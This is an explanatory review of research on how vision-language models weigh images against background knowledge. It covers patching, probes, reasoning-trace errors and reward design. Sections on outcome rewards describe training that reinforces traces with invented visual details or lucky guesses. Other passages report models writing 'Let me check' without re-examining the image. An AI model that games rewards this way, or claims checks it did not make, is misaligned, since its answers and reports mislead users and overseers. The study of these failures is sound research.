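Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching to find where in the model background knowledge wins over the image. They ran a model on the normal picture and on a grayscale copy, which usually lowers the margin. They then repeated the normal run but overwrote some of its activations with those from the grayscale run. If overwriting the activations at one place lowers the margin as much as the grayscale picture did, that place held the evidence that grayscale removes.

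The table shows the share of the drop that they reproduced in LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers.

| Layers overwritten | At the image positions | At the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 9–12 | 99% | 1% |
| 13–16 | 92% | 11% |
| 17–20 | 79% | 32% |
| 21–24 | 45% | 71% |
| 25–28 | 18% | 88% |
| 29–32 | 7% | 98% |

The two columns must cross somewhere, because the picture enters at the image positions and the answer comes out at the answer position. In the eleven models, they crossed between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. The crossing moved up to 9 percentage points of depth earlier when the edit used a blurred copy, and up to 19 points later when it used a different picture of the same scene.

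The crossing was at about the same depth when the image agreed with the prior, though this comparison rests on only 19 to 51 pictures per model. The researchers also found no difference between conflicts where the model's answer followed the image and those where it followed the prior. This second result bears on skipped checks because they had mapped only pictures where grayscale changed the margin by at least 0.5 logits, so the picture was affecting the margin even when the model gave the expected answer. In those cases, the visual evidence reached the answer position but was too weak to change the answer.

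Activations from the middle of the network also suggest that later layers can move a model away from the answer the image supports. The researchers converted the activations at the answer position into logits at about layer 20 of the three LLaVA models, as if the network ended there. On yes/no questions about real photographs that contradicted the model's default answer, these early logits matched the image 2 to 7 percentage points more often than the final answer did.

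### Removing and amplifying attention heads

Attention heads are the components that copy information between positions, and LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 of them. For each model, the researchers used half of the conflicts to find the 20 heads that pushed the answer most strongly towards the image, and the other half to test what those heads do.

To remove a head, they replaced its output at the answer position with its average over other pictures. Among cases where the model had originally answered from the image, removing all 20 heads switched 4–25% of answers to the prior on seven of the eight designs, compared with at most 6.5% for random sets of heads from the same layers. On Gemma-3 the figure was 2%, but a different way of choosing the heads raised it to 7%. These heads therefore affect the answer, but most answers still followed the image without them, so they are not the only route from the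 picture to the answer.

They amplified the chosen heads by tripling the difference between each head's output and its average. Across nine models, this corrected 12–33% of the pictures on which the model had followed the prior, and it did better than amplifying random sets of heads on eight of the nine. Each figure comes from only 31 to 72 pictures. On a second set of pictures, the chosen heads beat random ones on only five of the nine models, and amplifying them lost 3–12% of the cases in which the model had previously followed the image, so this is not a usable correction.

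Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that intervening against the image is far easier than intervening in its favour. Their experiments with heads support this only weakly. On eight of the nine models, tripling the heads recovered a larger share of the answers that had followed the prior than removing them lost of the answers that had followed the image, although tripling is also the bigger change. The failure on the second set of pictures is a better reason for doubt. Other heads may also be more effective targets. Vankadaru and DuTell cite *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), in which Lietzow and colleagues removed heads that favour the prior and reversed 68–96% of answers based on it. That experiment compared different prompts, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

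The result also did not hold for real photographs, where the object in question no longer mattered more than the rest of the picture. Of the 19 tests whose criteria the researchers had fixed in advance, two succeeded on every model, seven failed and seven gave mixed results. The models also had to complete only one short statement. In a long reasoning trace, a model writes hundreds of tokens, and an assumption such as "AB is a diameter" becomes part of the input for everything after it. The patching experiments did not track evidence through such a trace.

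### Reading a mirage from the activations

Patching changes activations, while a probe only reads them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. The simplest kind calculates

$$p(\text{label} = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *h* is a vector of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the probe beats chance on new examples, the activations contain information about the label. That does not show that the model uses this information.

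In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for mirages in responses to images that were present, although "mirage" usually requires a missing image. Such a response doesn't show whether the model relied on the image, so they made a substitute label by asking each question with and without its image and comparing the responses. They labelled the original response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said that it could not answer or expressed uncertainty about the missing image.

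A probe could learn to recognise topics instead of mirages, so the researchers also had another model reword each question four times. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not. Such pairs share an image and nearly the same question, so there are fewer irrelevant differences for a probe to pick up.

As a further control, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which classifies a response using only its words. The table compares it with the simple probe on two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Chance level for the probes is 50%.

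| Accuracy on paired questions | Ovis: probe | Ovis: words only | Qwen: probe | Qwen: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75% | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68% | 67% | 57% | 45% |

The probe beat the words-only classifier in every comparison, so word choice alone does not explain its accuracy on these pairs. Its advantage is clear for radiology but only 1 to 3 points in two of the other four comparisons. When the researchers trained on all their examples instead of just the pairs, the words-only classifier usually beat the simple probe. The control also cannot rule out phrasing or other text cues that depend on more than individual words.

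Another probe used the difference between activations with and without the image, and reached 71–97% on the paired questions. Its task may have been easier, because the label depends on how the model responded without the image.

The label can also apply to a model that did check the figure. In the 180° version of the circle example, such a model may give the same answer as one that assumes a diameter, and both may repeat that answer when the figure is missing. Both responses would then count as mirage-like, and the study did not edit images to separate the two cases.

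### Invented images or hints in the text?

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two mechanisms cause mirages. In the first, "textual biases", the model infers a likely answer from the question and ignores the image. In the second, "spurious images", the model forms an internal representation of visual content that is not there and answers as though it had seen that content. The second mechanism resembles the imputation that Ahmed and colleagues proposed, in which a model fills in the likely image.

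To separate the two, they measure how much the question's text helps the model towards the correct answer *a*\*:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here *Q* is the question and *Q*<sub>∅</sub> is the empty prompt "What is the answer?". In Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less likely. The model still produced mirages there, and a language model classified 98% of the questions that led to them as requiring the image, compared with 50–58% on the other two benchmarks.

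The researchers infer that radiology mirages mostly involve spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix both mechanisms. This would also explain why probes worked best on radiology, where they had only one mechanism to detect. But radiology questions also differ from the others in format, variety and many other ways. The researchers also trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not. This should have improved accuracy if the two groups corresponded to the two mechanisms, but it did not.

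Text that doesn't help the model reach the correct answer can still suggest a wrong one, so a low index does not show that the model formed an internal image. To show that, researchers would have to find the supposed representation, change it and see the described image change too. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not attempt this, and they call the two mechanisms a hypothesis in their conclusion, although they present them as a finding in their abstract.

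If the hypothesis is right, removing questions with revealing text from the training data would reduce only one kind of mirage. Preventing the other would require changing the model's internal representations.

### Is a skipped check a failure to look?

In the patching experiments, the models used much the same route to an answer whether or not the picture contradicted their background knowledge, and that knowledge could determine the answer even when evidence from the picture had reached the answer position. This suggests that "skipping a check" is an inaccurate description, at least for short answers, because it implies that the models left out a separate checking step.

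According to Vankadaru and DuTell, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion by decoding visual evidence from activations. It found that models encode this evidence even when they answer from background knowledge. In the circle example, the network could therefore carry information about the 160° label and still write "AB is a diameter", which would be a process failure rather than a perceptual one.

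Even so, not every override is a process failure. A probe may be able to decode a detail that the model could not report if asked. This may be why staged questions about a picture turned up few cases where a model had all the relevant information and still answered wrongly. When blur destroys the deciding detail, the failure is perceptual, as the large gains from restoring the object show.

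## Does longer reasoning make a model look less at the image?

In a long reasoning trace, each step builds on the text already written, so an unchecked claim near the start can lead to further errors.

Suppose the circle problem also asks for angle AOC. The model has already written "AB is a diameter" and worked out that angle B is 55°. It might go on with two more steps:

1. "O lies on AB, so angle OAC is the same as angle A, which is 35°."
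2. "OA and OC are radii, so angle OCA is also 35°, and angle AOC is 180 − 35 − 35 = 110°."

Both steps would be correct if AB were a diameter. But the label is 160°, so angle OAC is 25° and angle AOC is 130°.

The model could check its result and still miss the error. An angle at the centre is twice the angle at the circle, and twice 55° is 110°. The two calculations agree because both start from the false diameter. Checking the label would reveal the error, because the three angles around O would be 110°, 70° and 160°, which add up to 340° instead of 360°.

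This mechanism does not force a model to stop using the image, so we need experiments to find out whether longer traces make models use it less. Most experiments so far have been on small open-weight models.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models, trained to write long traces, with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters. On five tests of perception, every reasoning model hallucinated more than its base model.

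Later scores for some of the same models are less uniform. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison that includes the same five tests and three reasoning models that Liu and colleagues also studied. The first three rows below are percentages and the last two are graded scores, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Base model (7B) | R1-Onevision | OpenVLThinker | ThinkLite-VL |
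|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 47.3 | 43.0 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| MMEval-Pro | 70.6 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| VMCBench | 79.7 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| MMHal | 3.50 | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Bingo | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

R1-Onevision does no better than the base model on any test, but the other two beat the base model on MMEval-Pro and VMCBench. On the easiest part of POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in the image, all six reasoning models beat the base model's 82.1%. Prompts and settings may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers, but training a model to reason doesn't always make its perception worse.

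### Attention to the image

To explain the extra hallucinations, Liu and colleagues looked at attention. At each step, an attention head gives every token it can draw on a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The image's share is the total weight on the visual tokens. Qian and colleagues average this share over all the heads in a layer:

$$\text{image share} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_H}{H}$$

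where *H* is the number of heads and each *w* is the total weight that one head gives to the visual tokens.

By this kind of measure, Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning model gave less attention to the image than its base model did, especially in deeper layers, and more to the words of the instruction. When they made the model reason for longer, the image's share of attention fell further. In one example, the model correctly reported a gray wall after reasoning for the normal length but got the same question wrong after reasoning for longer.

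### What happens when the trace gets longer

Comparing two models can't isolate the effect of trace length, because training changes more than length. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the length within a single model. They capped the number of tokens, added the word "Wait" to make the model continue, or changed its activations directly. For the last method, they subtracted the average activations of short traces from those of long ones and added a small multiple of the difference at every layer.

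Accuracy generally rose as reasoning traces got longer, then fell. It peaked at longer traces for mathematical questions than for questions about what an image shows, where short or moderate traces worked best. An empty trace lowered accuracy on both kinds of question, so some reasoning helped these models even with perception. This is better evidence about the effect of length than the comparison between models, although changing a model's activations may affect more than the length of its traces.

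They summarise the trade-off in a score called RH-AUC. For each trace length *T*, they measure accuracy on reasoning questions, *R*, and performance on perception questions, *H*. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the lengths by *R*, and calculate the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{R_{i+1} - R_i}{2}\,(H_{i+1} + H_i)$$

In an invented example, a model's rescaled reasoning and perception scores are 0 and 0.8 with short traces, 1 and 1 with medium traces, and 0.6 and 0 with long traces. The order by reasoning score is short, long, medium, so the area is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44.

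A less accurate model can have a higher RH-AUC. ThinkLite-VL, with 7 billion parameters, answered 63.3% of the perception questions and 50.4% of the reasoning questions correctly and had an RH-AUC of 0.52. Ocean-R1-3B answered only 52.8% and 45.6% correctly but had an RH-AUC of 0.53. The rescaling probably explains this. If it stretches each model's own scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, the area under the curve reflects how accuracy changes with reasoning length, not how high accuracy is.

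### How errors pass from the trace to the answer

If a model treats its early errors as evidence in later steps, its answers should tend to be wrong when its reasoning traces are. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) asked R1-Onevision to describe photographs in detail, then counted the invented objects in each trace and each answer separately. The correlation between the two rates was more than 0.96.

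They also measured where the model's attention went as it wrote the answer. Less than 0.04 of it went to the image and the rest to the trace. These figures leave out the system prompt and the instruction, and including them could only lower the image's share.

The correlation does not show that the trace caused the errors in the answer. A photograph that is hard to make out could cause the same mistake in the trace and the answer, and an answer that describes a photograph will repeat much of a trace that just described it.

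*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in R1-Onevision and another model, MM-Eureka. When the trace contained an invented object, most answers did too, though a fair number did not. When the trace contained no invented objects, the answer almost never did.

They then ran a more direct test by trying to improve the answers through better traces. They first removed the 10% of tokens that seemed least important from each trace and trained the model on the shortened traces. Next, they trained it to prefer traces that a stronger model had corrected, together with the reference answers. The table shows the share of descriptions that mentioned at least one invented object.

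| Model | Original | After shortening | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 41.7% | 41.3% | 38.0% |

Each percentage comes from 300 photographs and is uncertain by about five or six points, so most of these changes are too small to interpret individually. All five models improved after both stages. Shortening alone did little, and R1-Onevision got worse by this measure, although the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell slightly in all five models.

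The second stage trained answers as well as traces. When the researchers dropped the joint score for the trace and answer but kept the separate score for the trace, Orsta-R1 stayed at 39.7%, no better than after shortening. Better traces may still be necessary for better answers, but on this evidence, training the trace alone was not enough.

### Which steps go wrong?

Ma and colleagues also divided traces into ordinary steps and associative ones, in which the model moves away from what the image shows and follows its own ideas. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three people checked them. Associative steps contained about five times as many hallucinations as ordinary ones. The definition partly guarantees this result, since a step that moves away from the image is more likely to contain something the image does not support.

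Their remedy makes certain words less likely during these steps. It uses "visual entropy", *E*, an estimate of how uncertain the model is about the image when it considers a word. If *E* is above 0.5 for the next word, they adjust the probability of every candidate word:

$$\hat{p} = p \cdot e^{-\alpha E}$$

With α = 0.75, a word with *E* = 0.8 keeps 55% of its weight. In PixelReasoner-7B, this adjustment cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from 22.0% to 15.4%, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose slightly. Applying it only to ordinary steps left the share at 21.8%. That fits the idea that associative steps cause most of the invented objects, but the adjustment is also weaker by design where visual entropy is low.

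Qian and colleagues instead looked at how uncertain the model is about its next word, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of word *v* at step *t*. They called a step high-entropy if its entropy was above 1.0, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely words. In traces for questions about everyday scenes and mathematics, entropy peaked mostly at words such as "However" and "Therefore", where the reasoning can change direction. Over 70% of errors appeared immediately after such points, and attention to the image was usually low there.

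The paper reports that errors were three times as likely around "However" or "Therefore" as in ordinary description, so the 70% doesn't only reflect how often these words appear. But drawing a conclusion is harder than describing a scene, so some of that difference would exist even if the model used the image equally well for both.

The model reconsidered without prompting in only 4 of 63 cases, and corrected itself in only 8 of 72 when the researchers prompted it to reflect. Even when it wrote something like "Let me check", its attention to the image did not recover. Such phrases are therefore poor evidence that a model has looked at the image again.

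High entropy is also a poor warning sign for the diameter step. If a model gives "diameter" a probability of 95% and one other word the remaining 5%, the entropy is only 0.2. A strong habit produces high-probability steps, so a method that acts only when entropy is high would miss them.

### Rewarding attention and forcing reflection

Qian and colleagues built a training method, V-STAR, on these findings. It has two parts, the first of which rewards attention to the image. At each high-entropy step, it calculates the image's average share of attention in layers 11 to 20, where the researchers had found the clearest difference between hallucinated and grounded words. The reward is 0.4 for a high share, 0.2 for a moderate one and 0 for a low one. The model also gets a bonus if its attention to the image stays high over the whole trace.

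The second part is forced reflection. When a response contains a word such as "However", the method sometimes adds an instruction to reflect, and the model continues from there. The researchers then delete the instruction and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to reconsider without being told. They keep only responses that end in a correct answer, but these can still contain unchecked steps.

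They applied V-STAR to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested each part separately.

| Training | MMEval-Pro | MMHal | Geometry3K | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.6 | 3.50 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 71.3 | 3.81 | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| With attention reward | 72.9 | 3.92 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| With forced reflection | 72.8 | 3.99 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| With both | 73.6 | 4.12 | 68.9 | 72.6 |

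V-STAR produced a large gain on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with figures, and most of that gain goes beyond what rewarding correct answers achieved. On MMVP, which tests fine visual details, the trained model scored 47.1 and the base model 47.3. V-STAR therefore seems to have improved how the model reasons about images more than how well it sees them.

The trained model also attended more to the image, but the training rewarded this. The increase shows that the reward worked, not that any particular step came to depend on the image.

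### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning in text often improves answers to questions about images. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 ordinary models on 12 kinds of task, with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the average effect of reasoning on each task for which the paper reports one.

| Task | Change with reasoning (percentage points) |
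|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Several images at once | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating an object | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to benefit and smaller ones often got worse.

One of their examples suggests why reasoning helps with mathematics. A figure showed four angles along a straight line, labelled as fractions of *x*. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the wrong option when asked for a direct answer. When it reasoned, it first copied the four labels into its trace, then set their sum equal to 180° and correctly found that *x* is 144°. Once the labels were in the text, the model could finish the problem without looking at the figure again.

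The same thing can happen in the circle problem. If the trace begins "angle AOB is labelled 160°", every later step can use that deciding detail. A correct reading carries forward by the same mechanism as a false assumption that a line is a diameter, so the first few steps matter a great deal.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often reasoning traces contained doubts about the reading of the image, such as "Let me double-check the image", and how often they contained doubts about the reasoning itself. Doubts about the image became steadily rarer as the trace went on, while doubts about the reasoning peaked in the middle. This pattern is not obviously a fault, since a person solving a geometry problem also reads the figure first and calculates afterwards.

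In a second test, which had more worrying results, the researchers used a mosaic to cover the details needed for the answer. The models expressed more doubt of both kinds but seldom declined to answer.

### Evidence from medicine

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. This is strong evidence against the idea that longer reasoning generally makes models less reliable. But the paper is about medical misinformation, and its experts annotated reasoning tasks based on case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A model can reason better about a patient's history without becoming more likely to check an X-ray.

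Another medical comparison suggests the opposite. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found that reasoning models hallucinated in 68.7% of responses and other models in 64.7%, and attributes this to reasoning traces that carry early false premises forward. Both rates are high because the 131 prompts had always made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate, according to the paper's journal version. The two groups also contained different models, so the four-point gap may have little to do with reasoning.

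Neither result tells us much about images. They do show that reasoning can reduce one kind of error while passing on another.

### Does low attention mean that the image was not used?

There are several reasons not to conclude from an attention share of less than 0.04 that the model has almost stopped looking at the image.

The image's share of attention falls automatically as the reasoning trace grows. Suppose an image takes up 256 tokens and an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. With 100 tokens of text, the image gets 72% of the attention. With 2,000, it gets 11%, even though the head still weights each image token the same as each text token.

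An average over heads can also hide the few that matter. If 20 of a model's 1,024 heads attended only to the image and the others ignored it, the average share of attention on the image would be 0.02. In the causal tests of attention heads, removing 20 heads was enough to make some answers follow the prior instead of the image.

Finally, information from the image can reach an answer through the reasoning trace. Once a model has copied a "160°" label from the image into its trace, it can attend to those characters instead of the visual tokens. Its attention to the image would then be low even though the answer depended on the label.

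High attention to the image does not prove that the model uses it correctly either, since a model can attend to a label and misread it. Attention shares can help locate a problem, but only an intervention can show whether a step depends on the image. An experiment could replace the 160° figure with the 180° figure halfway through a trace. If the model kept using its earlier reading, it was not going back to the image.

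### Do these results apply to frontier models?

Most of the evidence that reasoning makes models use images less comes from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, many of them versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to models with other designs. Even within their sample, the larger models did better with long reasoning traces.

Commercial reasoning models appeared to do better than open ones in 2025. Jin and colleagues found that open reasoning models gained little over their base models, while Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking improved on many reasoning tasks, by up to 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles. In one of their examples, a mosaic covered part of the image, and OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the covered area, found too little detail and declined to answer. Zooming lets a model look at the image again while it reasons, which the small models in these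 studies mostly could not do.

Frontier models write one token at a time, so they too can build on their own early mistakes, but how often they do is unknown. Outsiders cannot measure attention in closed models, and the tests with edited or conflicting images that included frontier models did not compare short traces with long ones. Running the same edited pairs at a low and a high reasoning setting would answer the question without access to the network.

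## Why does training on correct answers leave unchecked steps in place?

Many models learn to write reasoning traces through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and is usually 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. A process reward also depends on the intermediate steps.

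Outcome rewards are easy to assign because nobody has to read the reasoning trace. But this also means a model gets the same reward whether it checked a step against the image or guessed correctly.

### Three right answers, one reward

The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the model's other responses to the same question. If response *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

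$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the whole group. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model.

Suppose the label on angle AOB is 180°, so AB really is a diameter and angle B is 55°. The model writes four responses, whose rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

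| Response | What it writes | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the label | "The label is 180°, so AB is a diameter and C is 90°" | 55° | 1 | +0.58 |
| Assumes a diameter | "AB is a diameter, so C is 90°" | 55° | 1 | +0.58 |
| Misdescribes the figure but answers correctly | "The figure marks a right angle at C" (there is no such mark) | 55° | 1 | +0.58 |
| Misdescribes the figure and answers wrongly | "The label is 160°, so C is 80°" | 65° | 0 | −1.73 |

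GRPO equally reinforces all three traces that reach the right answer, including the one that relies on an invented right-angle mark. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this question, no matter how many of the traces were faulty.

An outcome reward penalises the diameter assumption on figures labelled 160°, because the assumption gives the wrong answer there. Whether the habit survives training therefore depends on how often it gives the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Illusion to Intention* that guessing can be the safer strategy, because inspecting an image can itself introduce errors. With invented numbers, suppose AB is a diameter in 97% of the training figures and the model misreads 5% of labels. Assuming a diameter then gives an average reward of 0.97 and reading the label gives 0.95,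 so training favours the assumption. By the information-gap argument, ignoring the image can reduce the reward very little, and for a model that reads poorly it can even increase the reward.

### Training without the images

If outcome rewards taught models to check images, training without images should teach them much less. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (April 2026). They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO on the 2,100 training problems of Geometry3K. One run used the original problems. In the others, they replaced every figure with a blank image, replaced it with a random figure from the same dataset, or deleted the conditions and the question from the text.

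They then tested the models on four benchmarks of visual mathematics with text and images intact. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Normal | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training on corrupted data gave the smaller model about half of the normal gain and the larger model nearly all of it or more. Random images beat normal ones by less than one point, which may be due to chance.

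A model can learn from blank figures because it sometimes gets the answer right anyway. The larger model solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems with blank figures before training and 14.1% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the traces that reach a right answer this way contain sound reasoning in text alongside the invented visual details, and that rewarding these traces strengthens reasoning in general.

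A higher benchmark score after this kind of training is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to check images. On the MathVerse benchmark, for example, normal training raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on questions whose text contains most of the information, but by only 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two types that depend most on the image.

The trained models still relied heavily on images. With blank images at test time, the normally trained 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 53.5% to 30.7%, and the score of the one trained on blank images fell from 53.2% to 31.5%. Training seems to have left their existing ability to use images in place while improving something else.

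The source of the improvement depends on the questions. *SeePhys Pro* (2026), a study of physics problems, traces the gains from training without images to leftover cues in the text and regularities in the data. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that training without images recovered much of the normal gain on Geometry3K but almost none on tasks that a model can solve only by looking. Rewarding correct answers can therefore teach a model to look at the image, provided that the text does not offer an easier way to answer.

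*Same Reward, Different Skills* also reports that after long training on normal images, with the vision encoder trained too, models did worse than their base model on pairs of edited images but kept their benchmark gains. Benchmark accuracy can therefore improve while answers come to depend less on the image.

### How PaLMR makes faithfulness a condition of reward

PaLMR, the training method of Li and colleagues, withholds the reward for a correct answer if the trace misdescribes the image. It works in four steps:

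1. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash describes each of 4,728 training images in a list of objects, attributes and relationships. It does not receive the question, so it cannot tailor the description to the answer.
2. The base model answers each question several times, and the best response becomes a reference.
3. During training, the model writes 16 responses to each question. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, compares each one with the reference and picks the one that conflicts less with the description. The order of the two is random, because such judges can favour a position.
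4. A response that loses the comparison earns nothing, even if its answer is right.

The reward is

$$R = S_{\text{vis}} \times (0.9\, S_{\text{ans}} + 0.1\, S_{\text{fmt}})$$

where *S*<sub>vis</sub> is 1 if the response wins the comparison and 0 otherwise, *S*<sub>ans</sub> scores the answer and *S*<sub>fmt</sub> scores the format. Li and colleagues chose comparisons because judges that scored one response at a time were unreliable on partly correct traces. In a check on 100 responses, the comparing judge agreed with people more than 88% of the time.

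They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with PaLMR and, for comparison, with an ordinary outcome reward on the same examples.

| Benchmark | Base model | Outcome reward | PaLMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.9 |
| MMMU | 56.4 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| MMStar | 64.3 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| MathVerse (vision-only questions) | 42.6 | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| MathVista | 68.2 | 74.1 | 73.8 |

PaLMR gains most on HallusionBench, where answers have to match the image, and does no better than the outcome reward on MathVista. All five benchmarks score final answers, so they give only indirect evidence about the reasoning traces that PaLMR is meant to correct.

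The judge makes each training step take 37.5% longer (546 seconds instead of 397). Having it give a verdict without reasoning first removed nearly all of the extra time, but its agreement with people fell to about 60% and the MMMU score fell to 57.3, slightly below the score with the outcome reward.

On a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, PaLMR scored 75.2 on HallusionBench and the outcome reward scored 75.3. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the reference responses, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If a stronger model wins almost every comparison with these responses, *S*<sub>vis</sub> is almost always 1 and the method becomes an ordinary outcome reward.

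### The lucky assumption still pays

If PaLMR's gate perfectly detected false claims about the image, the response in the circle example that invents a right-angle mark would earn 0. Without the small format score, the rewards would become 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Response | Advantage with outcome reward | Advantage with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the label | +0.58 | +1 |
| Assumes a diameter | +0.58 | +1 |
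| Misdescribes the figure but answers correctly | +0.58 | −1 |
| Misdescribes the figure and answers wrongly | −1.73 | −1 |

The gate corrects the third response but reinforces the lucky assumption that AB is a diameter more strongly than before. That assumption agrees with any accurate description of this figure, so a test for false claims should not reject it, whether or not the model checked it.

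Li and colleagues also tried a softer reward, which has the same limit. It adds a bonus of 0.5 for responses that are both correct and visually faithful. In the example, the rewards become 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the advantages become +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The bonus version scored slightly higher than PaLMR on MathVerse (48.2 against 47.5) but lower on MMStar (65.0 against 67.1).

In practice, PaLMR may still discourage some unchecked steps. Its judge also assesses depth and detail, so a response might beat the reference if it cites the label but not if it only asserts the claim. Responses trained with PaLMR became longer and tended to begin by analysing the image, while those trained with the outcome reward were shorter and went straight to the answer. On the chart of Pakistan's inflation rate, the PaLMR-trained model read the forecasts off the chart and answered 6.46%. These changes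 are encouraging, but a model can describe a figure first and still rely on background knowledge in the next step without checking the image.

### Checking claims one at a time

PaLMR gives one verdict on a whole response. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Perceval, a vision-language model designed to penalise only the faulty words. Perceval lists the claims in a response, compares each with the image and returns the exact passages that are wrong. It was trained on examples of Gemini 2.5 Pro checking responses in the same way.

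During GRPO training, Perceval's verdicts change the advantage of individual tokens:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |A_i|$$

Here *m* is 1 for a token inside a false claim and 0 for any other, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Min and colleagues used α = 0.1. In the circle example, this would lower the advantage of the words "The figure marks a right angle at C" from +0.58 to +0.52. Training would still make those words more likely, because the answer was right. Even α = 1 would only reduce the advantage to zero, so this formula never makes a false claim in a correct response less likely.

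With a much stronger penalty (α = 0.3), a model with 3 billion parameters scored 78.5% on V\*, a test of finding small details in 191 large images. This was worse than its score with no penalty. The researchers think this was because the penalty also applied to harmless words inside the marked passages.

| Test | Model size | Base model | Outcome reward | With Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 3 billion | 60.7% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
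| V\* | 7 billion | 62.3% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| MathVision | 7 billion | 27.0% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| ChartQA | 7 billion | 84.3% | 85.2% | 84.4% |

On V\*, the smaller model answered six more questions correctly than it did when trained with the outcome reward, and the larger model answered four more. Perceval can also help after training, by cutting a response off before its first false claim and letting the model continue from there. With up to 16 rounds of this, the smaller model reached 89.5% on V\*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 responses.

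One of their examples looks much like a skipped check. The question was whether a blue truck is to the left or right of a white vehicle. The model trained on outcomes asserted that the truck was on the left without first locating the white vehicle. The model trained with Perceval located the white vehicle, then the truck, and correctly answered "right". Penalising false claims can therefore lead a model to check more, at least where unchecked claims are often false.

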